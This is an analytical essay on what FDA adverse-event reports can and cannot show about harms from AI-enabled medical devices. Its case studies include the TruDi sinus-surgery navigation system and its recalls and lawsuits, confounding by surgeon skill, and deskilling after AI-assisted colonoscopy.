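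Some of the spread comes from the dates and from the growth of the FDA's list. But Lin and colleagues searched almost a year later than the period Babic and colleagues covered and found about half as many reports. The most likely reason is that they matched reports to devices by the number the FDA assigns when it authorizes a device, which few reports include. The first review ran into this problem and also searched by manufacturer and device name.

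A bigger source of disagreement is what counts as an AI device. The first review excluded every device that approval documents and marketing material did not confirm used machine learning. Five of the excluded devices had each produced more than 1,000 search results. One had produced 11,848, about 44 times the number of reports in the final sample, so including it would have far outnumbered the rest of the sample. The review also left out blood glucose meters because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning, whereas Babic and colleagues included Dario's blood glucose monitor, which accounts for 275 of their 943 reports.

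The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices doesn't settle whether a report concerns AI either. According to Reuters, the agency compiled the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and says it is not comprehensive. A device can also be on the list because of one AI feature while its reports concern a cracked handle or a dead battery.

Most of the reports concern a few products. In the first review, one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of their reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product code, in which the four largest codes add up to 776 reports, or 82 percent. Either way, Dario's monitor and a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes, which has 319 reports, together make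 up 63 percent of the sample. That is enough to hide a pattern in any smaller product.

The bioMérieux reports also show how hard it is to define an AI failure. Most of them describe the system naming the wrong microorganism. The system compares a sample with a collection of known profiles, and many of the errors seem to come from limits in that collection. A microbiologist could call this a gap in a reference library, while an engineer could call it a lack of the right training data.

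### How many of the reports concern the AI

Reviewers have given three rather different answers to this question. In the first review, two investigators independently read each of the 266 reports and assigned it a main cause. They attributed 218 reports (82 percent) to problems in acquiring data, most of them mechanical, such as scanner arms that moved without a command, broken parts and scans that stopped midway, and only 25 (9 percent) to an algorithm producing a wrong result. But the mammography machine has a large effect on this last percentage. If none of the 25 algorithm errors came from that machine, they make up 30 percent of the reports on all other devices.

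A 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine* examined 429 reports and classified 25.2 percent as potentially related to AI. Another 34.5 percent contained too little information to tell. The share potentially related to AI could therefore range from about 25 percent, if none of the unclear reports were, to about 60 percent, if all of them were. This is probably the most honest of the three answers because it keeps the unclear reports separate.

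Reuters found that at least 115 of the 1,401 device reports it examined, or 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Because the count depends on what the reports mention, it can include problems unrelated to the AI, such as a faulty login screen. It can also omit AI errors, such as a missed tumor, if the person who wrote the report focused on the injury and didn't mention software.

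The first review also separated device problems from problems with how people used the devices. Only 18 reports (7 percent) described use problems, but patients were harmed in ten of those, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. The investigators calculated that use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95 percent confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The reporting rules could explain much of that difference. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but doctors' harmless mistakes are seldom reported, so the use problems in the database will tend to be the harmful ones.

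Missing context makes all of these judgments harder. Babic and colleagues found that all 943 of their AI reports lacked the location of the event, but so did 90 percent of device reports in general. The date of the event was missing from 32 percent of the AI reports and 22 percent of all reports, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 percent and 13 percent. They also reported that 73 percent of the AI reports did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for all devices. The counts printed beside the 73 percent, 610 of 943, come to 65 percent, which is still much higher than the figure for all devices.

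Part of this gap may be due to Dario, which sells its monitor directly to consumers. In one report, the company noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another that it had repeatedly failed to reach the user. A hospital's biomedical engineer would usually be easier to reach. These blanks matter more for AI than for a scalpel, since a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another whose patients differ from those it was trained on.

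Researchers ran a language-processing program over all of MAUDE for a study of patient deaths published in 2021, though Babic and colleagues judged in 2025 that analyzing the narratives on a large scale was not feasible. Missing information is a harder problem than reading the text, because no program can recover the software version or the model's output from a narrative if nobody wrote them down.

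### Who decided the cause

Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports in the first review, so most of the explanations are theirs. They have the best evidence, including the logs and the returned devices, but also the most to lose from an unfavorable finding. The individual cases show how much an explanation depends on who gave it and what that person could see.

HeartFlow blamed an analyst for its false negative. Babic and colleagues accept this and argue that "injury" was therefore the wrong category, because the device was not the cause. That is doubtful, because the federal definition includes user error and it is not clear that the analyst was a user. A committee at NICE, which assesses medical technology for the health service in England, questioned whether the product's results were reproducible, because a case analyst takes part in the mathematical modeling. A hospital that orders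 the analysis gets the analyst's work along with the software's, so an analyst's mistake is a failure of the product even if the trained model worked correctly.

HeartFlow had an interest in protecting its software's reputation, although blaming the analyst hardly clears the company. It could also compare what the model had produced with what the analyst had changed, which would settle whether the AI contributed. The sample has 101 reports under this product code, seven of them for injuries, and for each one the reader has to ask which work was the software's and which was the analyst's.

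In the two Dario deaths, the families made the judgment. They had no obvious reason to protect Dario, but they might not have known whether a false reading had led to a wrong dose of insulin. The monitor's stored readings could have helped to show whether one had.

*Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* recommends following up death reports by asking about the clinical course, the cause of death, which product was involved and why it is thought to have contributed. Nothing in the account of the Dario deaths suggests that anyone obtained this information. Since the category also covers deaths of unknown cause, Dario had some reason to use it for the user with many health problems, even though nobody blamed the monitor.

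The complaint about Sonio Detect, which analyzes prenatal ultrasound images, is unusual because the reporter blamed the AI outright. The reporter told the FDA that the algorithm "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts", but mentioned no harm to any patient. (Reuters dates the report to June 2025 in its article and to June 2022 in a caption.) Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything.

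This reply does not deny that the labels were wrong. The FDA's silence is also weak evidence, since the agency may not have investigated. The reporter could see a wrong label on the screen but not how it got there. The model might have misidentified the structure, or other code might have attached a correct label to the wrong part of the image. An engineer could have checked this with a few of the images and the software version. The complaint names the AI more clearly than any of the other reports, but it includes almost no information that could be used to test the accusation.

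At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which doctors implant under the skin, had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It later told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It said some of the others came from problems displaying data, not from the AI. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

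Medtronic's account is plausible, and probably only Medtronic has the recordings needed to check it. But even if it is correct, a rhythm that the monitor detected but did not display properly is still a product failure, because a doctor can't act on a rhythm they never see. The one missed rhythm also remains unexplained. Medtronic uses the AI to reduce false alerts and warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. The AI caused the miss only if the monitor picked up the rhythm and the AI then dismissed it. Medtronic could check this by rerunning the recording with the AI off.

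"User confusion" and "use error" need particular care with AI, because a correct output can still mislead. The first review included five people who had heart attacks while a consumer ECG device showed a normal heart rhythm. The manufacturer called these use errors because the device checks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks. Its description of the device was right, since a person can have a normal rhythm during a heart attack. But one of the five delayed going to the hospital because of the result. On the counterfactual test, the output caused that delay, even without a malfunction, if the person would have gone sooner without it.

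Babic and colleagues want an independent party to investigate serious injuries and deaths before the reports are filed. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but it would also delay reports that already tend to arrive late. The investigator would still need the manufacturer's logs.

### Deaths in other categories

The Dario reports put two deaths in the "death" category that may have had nothing to do with the device. A much more common mistake is to leave a death out of that category. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device* (2021) describes a search of MAUDE reports on all kinds of devices from the end of 1991 to April 2020. A language-processing program looked for phrases such as "patient expired" and found 290,141 reports that appeared to involve a death or serious injury. The people who filed them had classified 52 percent as deaths and put the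 rest in other categories or none.

The researchers then read a sample of the reports outside the death category and found that the patient had died in 23 percent of them. That works out to roughly 31,500 deaths filed under other categories, or 17 percent of all deaths in the reports.

The misfiled deaths matter because the FDA routinely reviews every report only in the death category, so a death that a manufacturer files as a malfunction may get no individual attention. The study did not look at AI devices separately, but the first review of AI reports found two deaths, one of which was in the "other" category. In that report, an anonymous reporter complained that insulin-dosing software lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively, and mentioned "several unfortunate outcomes including one patient death". The manufacturer could not confirm the events. A search limited to the death category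 would have missed this report.

Some of the misfiled deaths may reflect honest judgments that the device did not contribute to them. IMDRF has a code, "death not related to reported adverse event", that lets a manufacturer record a patient's death without blaming the product. The guidance's example is a defibrillator that correctly withheld a shock from a patient who then died. The code would have suited the Dario death that the family called unrelated to the monitor. But it also lets the manufacturer decide whether a death is unrelated, and an AI that failed to raise a needed alarm can look much like a device that was never involved.

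### Devices with no reports at all

Lin and colleagues found no adverse event reports for 655 of their 691 devices, or 95 percent. This figure is as ambiguous as the low count for standalone software, and some of these devices may have had reports that lacked an authorization number. Only 2.0 percent of devices the FDA had cleared since 2021 had a report, compared with 7.1 percent of older ones, which could mean that newer AI is safer or that it has been in use for less time.

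The reports that do exist carry some information. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39 percent), compared with 26 of the 655 without (4 percent). Heavy use could explain some of this difference, because a widely used device has more chances to generate a report and to reveal a fault. A recall can also prompt people to report problems they had ignored. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern even for the least informative problem code, "insufficient information", where nine of the 18 devices had been recalled. Their statistical model estimated that these devices had about three times the recall risk of others, but the uncertainty range included no difference.

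Lin and colleagues could not link any adverse event report to 26 of the 40 devices that manufacturers recalled. A few of those recalls were for faults unlikely to hurt anyone, such as poor documentation of quality procedures. Others involved software that calculated the wrong dose, mixed up patients' scans or was not sensitive enough to catch disease in time.

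## Why a rise in reports after an AI upgrade proves little

Report counts look most like evidence against AI when they jump after a company adds AI to a product already on sale. That happened with the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about the device in roughly the three years before that, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 since. According to the reports, none of which has been confirmed, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Their injuries included a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, a punctured skull base and two strokes.

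### What the machine learning added

TruDi uses a magnetic field to locate a surgical instrument. A pad beneath the patient's head emits the field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement. At the start of the operation, the surgeon traces the patient's face with a probe so the software can line up the head with an earlier CT scan. The screen then shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

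None of this requires a trained model. The original system, which the FDA cleared in March 2018, already tracked instruments this way, according to a consultancy's copy of the clearance documents, Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)* (2018). Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2020) shows that surgeons could also mark planning points and warning beacons on the scan before the AI was added.

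The upgrade automated some of that planning with two features described in Acclarent (2022). TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan, and the labels trigger an alert to the surgeon when an instrument comes near. TruPath calculates the shortest valid path that doesn't cross bone.

On this description, the AI does not work out where the instrument is, but most of the injuries allegedly involved TruDi giving surgeons wrong information about the instrument's location. A magnetic system can get a location wrong for many reasons unrelated to AI. In the 2020 manual, Acclarent warned about metal objects, electrical noise from cell phones, electrocautery and movement of the pad.

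The AI could still have contributed. If TruSeg puts an artery in the wrong place, the alert may come late or not at all, and the surgeon might report that the system had the location wrong. Surgeons who trust the alerts may also pay less attention to the view through the endoscope. The release containing the AI may also have disturbed the older tracking code, which would be a fault in the upgrade but not in the trained model.

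### The missing number of procedures

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year. A hundred in four years is 25 a year, or 9.4 times as many. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large. If the reports were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 5 to 19.

Injuries rose by a similar factor, from one in the three years before the upgrade to at least 10 in the four years after it. They made up about an eighth of reports before the upgrade and about a tenth after. One would expect similar shares if use or reporting had grown overall, but a single earlier injury is too little to rely on.

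Because expected reports equal uses times harm probability times reporting probability, the change between two periods breaks down the same way:

ratio of report rates = change in uses × change in risk × change in reporting probability

"Risk" here has to include malfunctions that hurt nobody, since they probably account for most of the reports. Reuters' counts supply only the left side of the equation.

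Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons used TruDi 4,000 times a year before the upgrade and 12,000 times a year after it, and that 1 percent of procedures had a reportable problem in both periods. There would be 40 problems a year before the upgrade and 120 after it. If the chance of a problem being reported also rose from 6.7 percent to 20 percent, the FDA would receive 2.7 reports a year before the upgrade and 24 after it. Reports would increase ninefold even though the risk per procedure stayed the same.

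Other assumptions fit the same 9.4-fold rise equally well:

| Procedures per year | Reporting probability | Implied risk per procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 9.4 times as high |
| Tripled | Unchanged | 3.1 times as high |
| Tripled | Tripled | About the same |
| Five times as many | Tripled | About 38 percent lower |
| Unchanged | Halved | About 19 times as high |

Threefold growth in procedures would not be unusual for a product launched in 2018. If annual use had risen in a straight line from zero, average use in years four to seven would be 3.3 times the average in the first three years. The earlier period also includes 2020, when hospitals postponed many elective surgeries. A threefold change in reporting is also plausible, given the 17-fold gap between the two types of implanted defibrillator.

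Acclarent's owners could probably estimate the number of procedures from sales of navigated instruments. The 2020 manual limits most of these instruments to one scan and to 24 hours from first connection, so most operations should use up at least one.

A complication can make up a large share of reports and still be rare among procedures. Segar, Lambeth and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, examined 6,930 MAUDE reports on catheters that treat an irregular heartbeat with electrical pulses. For one model, Farapulse, 15.6 percent of the reports involved fluid around the heart or tamponade, in which the fluid compresses the heart. But a registry of 17,642 Farapulse procedures recorded tamponade in only 0.36 percent of them. The registry figure is much closer to a patient's risk because it is a share of procedures rather than of reports.

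### What else changed after 2021

Procedure volume is only one of the rival explanations for the TruDi reports. Each explanation would leave evidence in records that companies or hospitals should have.

| Rival explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Surgeons did more procedures | Sales of single-use instruments; hospital billing data |
| Other hardware or software changed | Software version and instrument lot for each event, matched to recalls |
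| A new owner reported more readily | Share of complaints that each owner sent to the FDA |
| Lawsuits prompted reports | Source of each report, and the gap between event and report |
| Several reports described one event | Event date, hospital and serial number |
| Surgeons took on harder cases | Procedure codes and patients' CT scans |

Faults outside the AI have the most evidence, because TruDi's owners have recalled parts of the system at least five times for problems that could make it display an instrument wrongly. The first recall, in March 2019, came more than two years before the AI was added. Calibration faults in three lots of suction instruments made the system show the wrong tip orientation, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0825-2020* (2020).

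Acclarent recalled 1,543 more suction instruments for incorrect calibration on November 12, 2021, the month after it promoted the AI features on Twitter. The recall notice, reproduced in RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), lists damage to the carotid artery and leaks of cerebrospinal fluid among the possible harms. The period "after AI" therefore began at almost the same time as a recall for a fault that could cause the injuries people later reported.

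Two later recalls also concerned hardware. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, recalled 265 miscalibrated suction instruments that July, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, 0 Degrees* (2024). In October 2025 it recalled 1,198 adapters because some combinations of adapter and patient tracker might not meet the accuracy specification, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

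The recall closest to the AI came in September 2023, after software version 2.3.1 displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change". A fault that affects one type of instrument looks more like an error in that instrument's settings than a mislabeled scan, but the FDA's entry does not describe the change. Acclarent also asked customers to phone in any problems with the curette, which would have made reports more likely.

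The AI features also changed. In July 2023 the FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi, which supported more tools and added manual editing of the segmentation and a 3D view of the path, according to Innolitics. Its average location error in simulated operations was 1.2 millimeters, compared with 1.1 for version 2. Tracking was evidently about as accurate as before on the test bench, although a bench test cannot reproduce a crowded operating room.

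Surgeons may also have handled harder cases after the AI upgrade. The 2018 clearance covered sinus procedures, and the FDA extended it to skull base surgery in January 2020, according to Innolitics. If surgeons took up the new use gradually, most of the skull base operations would fall after the upgrade.

There is less evidence for the remaining explanations. Duplicate reports could account for part of the rise. If every event after the upgrade had produced two reports and every earlier event one, removing the duplicates would lower the ratio from 9.4 to 4.7. Advertising by law firms could also have prompted reports. Morgan & Morgan's advertisement *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?* tells patients with complications that a defective TruDi system "could be responsible", but it is undated and may have appeared too late to affect Reuters' count.

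A single four-year total doesn't show when the reports were made. Plotting them by month would be an easy first test of several explanations. A jump in 2024 would point to the new owner, and a cluster after a recall notice would point to the recall.

### Two lawsuits and one surgeon

Both of the reported stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in Fort Worth in June 2022. In this operation, a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and a stroke. Dean also operated on Donna Fernihough, who had the same type of operation on May 19, 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Donna Fernihough* page. Fernihough alleges that a carotid artery was damaged and that she had a stroke that day.

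According to Reuters, Ralph's lawyer has argued in court that Dean's records show the surgeon was unaware of being close to the carotid artery. A court order keeps those records private. Even if the description is accurate, the explanation could be a wrong tip position, a missing alert or a surgeon who had lost track of the anatomy.

Fernihough alleges more broadly that Acclarent wanted AI as "a marketing tool", went ahead with the upgrade although Dean had warned of unresolved issues, and accepted a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning. Acclarent specified tracking accuracy in millimeters, so the 80 percent figure more likely describes how often the software was meant to get a label or a path right. An error rate of one label in five could be harmless for a sinus wall but dangerous for an artery.

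Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were still ongoing in February 2026. It says it only distributed TruDi, and the FDA's clearance documents list another company, Biosense Webster (Israel), as the physical manufacturer. That may matter for liability, but it has no bearing on what caused the strokes.

Integra told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when an adverse event occurred. It added that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Integra is right that the reports cannot establish a cause. But the recalls show that TruDi could display instruments in the wrong place, and that its owners knew this could injure patients. The recalls do not establish that this happened to Ralph or Fernihough, and Reuters does not mention a recalled instrument in either operation.

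Dean performed both operations, so the two strokes are weaker evidence about TruDi than two strokes under unconnected surgeons would be. The operations shared a surgeon's technique and choice of patients, and possibly the same machine. This does not mean that Dean was at fault. Dean had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from the company through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. A surgeon with those ties may have used TruDi far more often than most, and would then see more of its failures even with above-average skill. Dean's total number of TruDi operations would help show whether two carotid injuries were unusual.

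### What the increase justifies

The increase is a signal, and because the reports include two strokes, it warrants an investigation that separates the AI's effects from those of the rest of the product. It does not support the claim in one of the lawsuits that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the AI, because that comparison requires the risk per procedure in both periods. It would also be a poor reason to switch the AI off everywhere. If TruSeg's alerts prevent more injuries than its errors cause, switching it off would leave patients worse off, and the FDA's database does not include the injuries it prevents. In the meantime, reminding surgeons to check the displayed position against anatomy they can see would take little effort.

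Investigators could start by removing duplicates and dividing the number of events by the number of procedures. Hospitals rarely install an update on the same day, so investigators could then check whether problems per procedure rose at each hospital soon after it installed the AI version, whatever the calendar date. Such a rise would make the upgrade suspect. If the rate rose just as much at hospitals still running the old version, something else would be responsible.

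That comparison cannot separate the effect of the trained model from that of other changes in the same release. To separate them, investigators would need to know whether the surgeon had TruSeg or TruPath switched on in each operation. If location errors were just as common with both features off, that would suggest a problem with the tracking system. But surgeons may turn the features on for their hardest cases, so investigators would need to adjust for difficulty before attributing a higher error rate to the model.

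Each injury needs to be investigated individually, starting with the software version, the instrument lot, the labeled scan and the recorded tip positions. An engineer could use these to replay the case. But version 2 of TruDi did not support archiving patient data, according to Innolitics, and the FDA did not clear the version that supported it until July 21, 2023, two months after Fernihough's operation. For both Texas strokes, the only evidence may be the screenshots and video clips that someone in the operating room chose to save.

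## Separating the AI's effect from the surgeon's skill

One surgeon performed both operations behind the Texas lawsuits, so even perfect recordings of them could not show how another surgeon would have done with the same software. Harm in the operating room can come from the AI, from the person using it, or from how that person reacts to the AI. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know who used the AI, on which patients, and how well the same surgeons did without it.

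### What affects what in an operation

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which things affect which. For an operation with an optional AI tool, the arrows run:

- from the surgeon's skill to AI use, to the surgeon's response to the AI, and to harm
- from the difficulty of the case to AI use and to harm
- from the hospital to AI use, because it buys the tool, and to harm, because its nurses and equipment matter too
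- from the hospital to skill and difficulty, because it hires the surgeons and decides who gets the hard cases
- from AI use to the surgeon's response, and from that response to harm
- from AI use to the surgeon's skill in later operations

A tool that only displays information can help or harm a patient only through the surgeon's response, whereas an AI that moves an instrument itself could cause harm directly. But AI use and harm also share causes. If less skilled surgeons use the AI more, patients treated with it will do worse on average even if the software has no effect.

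Surgeon skill is a confounder when it affects both who uses the AI and who gets hurt, and an analyst has to adjust for it. Skill can also be an effect modifier if the AI helps some surgeons more than others. Most hospitals want to know which surgeons it helps most, and a single average doesn't show that. Skill can also be a consequence of using the AI, if months of working with it leave surgeons better or worse at working without it. Adjusting for that change would be a mistake, because the AI caused it.

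### How much skill matters

Differences in skill between surgeons could easily hide the effect of a software feature. The classic evidence is a study of weight-loss surgery, *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), in which 20 Michigan surgeons each submitted one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the ratings with a registry of 10,343 patients. After adjustment for patients' risks, surgeons in the bottom quarter had a complication rate of 14.5 percent, against 5.2 percent in the top quarter. Death rates were 0.26 and 0.05 percent respectively.

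*Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, reports a similar result for bowel surgery. Complications occurred in 25 percent of patients whose surgeons' videos failed an assessment, compared with 8.7 percent of those whose surgeons' videos passed. But skill does not always carry over from one operation to another. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass did not predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy, another weight-loss operation. Complication rates were 5.7, 6.4 and 5.5 percent for surgeons rated in the top, middle and bottom groups. A surgeon's record with ordinary instruments may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same surgeon works with an AI.

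Experience is an imperfect substitute for skill, but it is easy to count. Surgeons do get faster with practice on a new machine. *Robotic cholecystectomy during surgical training* followed 441 robotic gallbladder removals at a teaching center and found that operating times ran above average until about the 13th procedure, then stayed near the average until the 29th. Five of the six complications occurred in this learning phase, but so did 80 percent of the operations, so about five would be expected there even if complications were spread evenly.

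Experience can even appear harmful. *Anatomical Risk Factors for Technical Failure of the Perclose Vascular Closure Device* covers 20 operators using a device that closes the puncture in an artery after a procedure. Failure rates were 10.1 percent for operators with up to 40 previous cases and 11.4 percent for those with more. This is most likely because the experienced operators got more of the emergencies and larger punctures. Adjusting for these factors weakened the link between experience and failure but did not remove it, probably because the records left out some of the things that made cases hard.

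The hospital matters separately from the surgeon. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* uses British registry data to link busier hospitals to fewer serious complications, but the data can't show whether the surgeons, the nursing or something else explains the difference.

### Why the weaker surgeons may get the AI

The best evidence that AI helps some operators more than others comes from colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the bowel. The AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period when they used such a tool. The seven inexperienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies,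 found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of patients before the AI and 39.5 percent with it. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3 to 26.7 percent, which is no clear change.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomized trials and also found a benefit for less experienced doctors. Surgical robots seem to narrow the gap between more and less skilled surgeons in a similar way, although the surgeon controls the robot's arms throughout and no AI makes decisions. *Technology, Skills, and Performance* (Ashtari Tafti) examined prostate cancer operations in England from 2004 to 2018. By one of the study's measures of skill, patients of less skilled surgeons were about six percentage points more likely to suffer an adverse event in conventional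 surgery, but this difference nearly vanished when surgeons used the robot.

Pedersen and colleagues recommend that hospitals give the polyp tool to trainees and early-career doctors first. That is sensible advice, and if surgical departments did the same with an AI tool, it would make the tool look dangerous. Here is an invented example with 2,000 operations:

| Surgeons | AI cases | Harmed with AI | Non-AI cases | Harmed without AI |
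|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 12 (6%) |
| More skilled | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 43 (4.3%) | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) |

Patients do better with the AI whichever kind of surgeon they have. Yet the overall harm rate is 4.3 percent with AI and 2.8 percent without it, because less skilled surgeons performed 80 percent of the AI cases and 20 percent of the others. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here even though the exact number of procedures is known. The TruDi figures lacked that number, but knowing it would not have helped separate the AI's effect from the surgeon's skill.

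Separating the two effects requires comparing harm rates with and without the AI for the same mix of surgeons. Each group of surgeons performed half of the 2,000 operations, so the two groups count equally. If all the surgeons had used the AI, the expected rate would be the average of 5 and 1.5 percent, or 3.25 percent. If none had, it would be 4 percent. The AI therefore prevents about seven or eight harms per 1,000 operations.

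Adjusting for skill only works if the analyst can tell who is skilled. Suppose the hospital's labels are wrong for one case in five, in both directions. Among the cases labeled "less skilled", harm would be 4.8 percent with AI and 4.0 percent without. Among those labeled "more skilled", it would be 3.3 and 2.2 percent. The AI would look harmful in both groups, and the analyst would reach the wrong conclusion despite adjusting for skill. Labels this inaccurate are quite possible if they are based on years of practice. In the Norwegian study, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps than their seniors even before the AI was introduced, perhaps because they looked more carefully or overestimated the polyps' size.

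The bias can also go the other way. In England, a simple comparison would overstate the robot's benefit, because the less skilled surgeons used it least, even though they had the most to gain from it, and the patients who got robotic surgery were younger and healthier.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

The AI's effect on the surgeon's response is the easiest causal link to test, because researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the advice did not significantly protect them. Random assignment rules out the possibility that accuracy was lower with the AI because weak diagnosticians had chosen to use it.

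Field evidence is harder to interpret. At 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these, 67 appeared in the final medical notes, but some clinicians may have planned the same treatment anyway, so the tool did not necessarily mislead them in every case. The tool also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that in a later trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failed about as often with the tool as without it. Harmful advice evidently gets into medical notes, but it is much less certain how often it affects patients.

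Loss of skill takes longer to show. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, identified direct evidence of it in only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers did without AI, in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, the type of polyp most likely to lead to cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

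If the fall is real, it should worry anyone who reads adverse-event reports, because a cancer missed in a colonoscopy with the AI switched off would look unrelated to the AI. Anyone who reported the miss would blame the doctor, but more likely nobody would report it, since no AI device was in use.

But the study had no comparison group, and it covered only three months on either side of the change, so seasonal effects or differences between patients could have affected the result. Once doctors had AI, they may also have chosen which patients to examine without it, and easier or lower-risk patients would have fewer adenomas to find. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called the work hypothesis-generating.

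The letters differed on what the fall would mean. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, preferred the term "skill reallocation": doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may shift their attention to exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They distinguished this from automation bias, in which a clinician making a decision defers to a wrong suggestion. Reallocation becomes hazardous only when the AI fails, so they wanted hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it off. Levartovsky and Kopylov were more concerned. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on, and inferred that doctors were waiting for the AI's boxes to appear instead of searching.

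The Norwegian study, which shares an author with the Polish one, found no loss of skill. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, because the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients when their unassisted work got worse. That explanation fits both results, but so does a smaller loss among the Norwegian doctors than the Polish ones, since the Norwegian interval allows for a fall in the odds of almost a quarter. Okumura and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Henry and East*, also found no decline over a longer period, but their doctors alternated between AI and non-AI cases, which makes it difficult to distinguish skills they learned through using the AI from its direct help.

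### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* used a language-processing program to collect 10,624 MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Because the surgeon moves every instrument, these robots should be a good test of what device reports reveal about the operator.

The researchers had the manufacturer's count of procedures, which most studies of MAUDE lack. Annual reports rose about 32-fold after 2006, while annual procedures rose tenfold. Injuries and deaths per procedure stayed roughly level from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000. Early adopters may have become much better while a stream of beginners kept the average where it was. The reports don't separate these two groups, so the level rate doesn't show that surgeons failed to improve.

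They also read the reports of deaths and a sample of those of injuries up to 2012 to see what the reporters blamed:

| Cause given | Deaths (86) | Injuries (410) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by surgeon or staff | 7% | 7% |
| Risks of surgery, or the patient's history or health | 62% | 4% |
| Device malfunction | Not a category | 62% |
| No cause given | 31% | 19% |

The remaining injuries had causes such as poor positioning of the patient. The first row is not a reliable measure of the share of harm due to surgeons, because manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 percent of all the reports, and harm that involves only human error is less likely to enter a device database. "Risks of surgery" can also include harm that depends on the surgeon's skill. Uncontrolled bleeding is a known risk of an operation, and a less skilled surgeon will cause more of it.

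Looking for a single cause is often a mistake, as one report shows. An electronic part failed, and the robot shut down with an unrecoverable error. The team lacked training in handling such errors, and the surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of converting to a conventional operation. The procedure ran very long, and the patient was injured. A better part, better training or a different decision might have prevented the injury.

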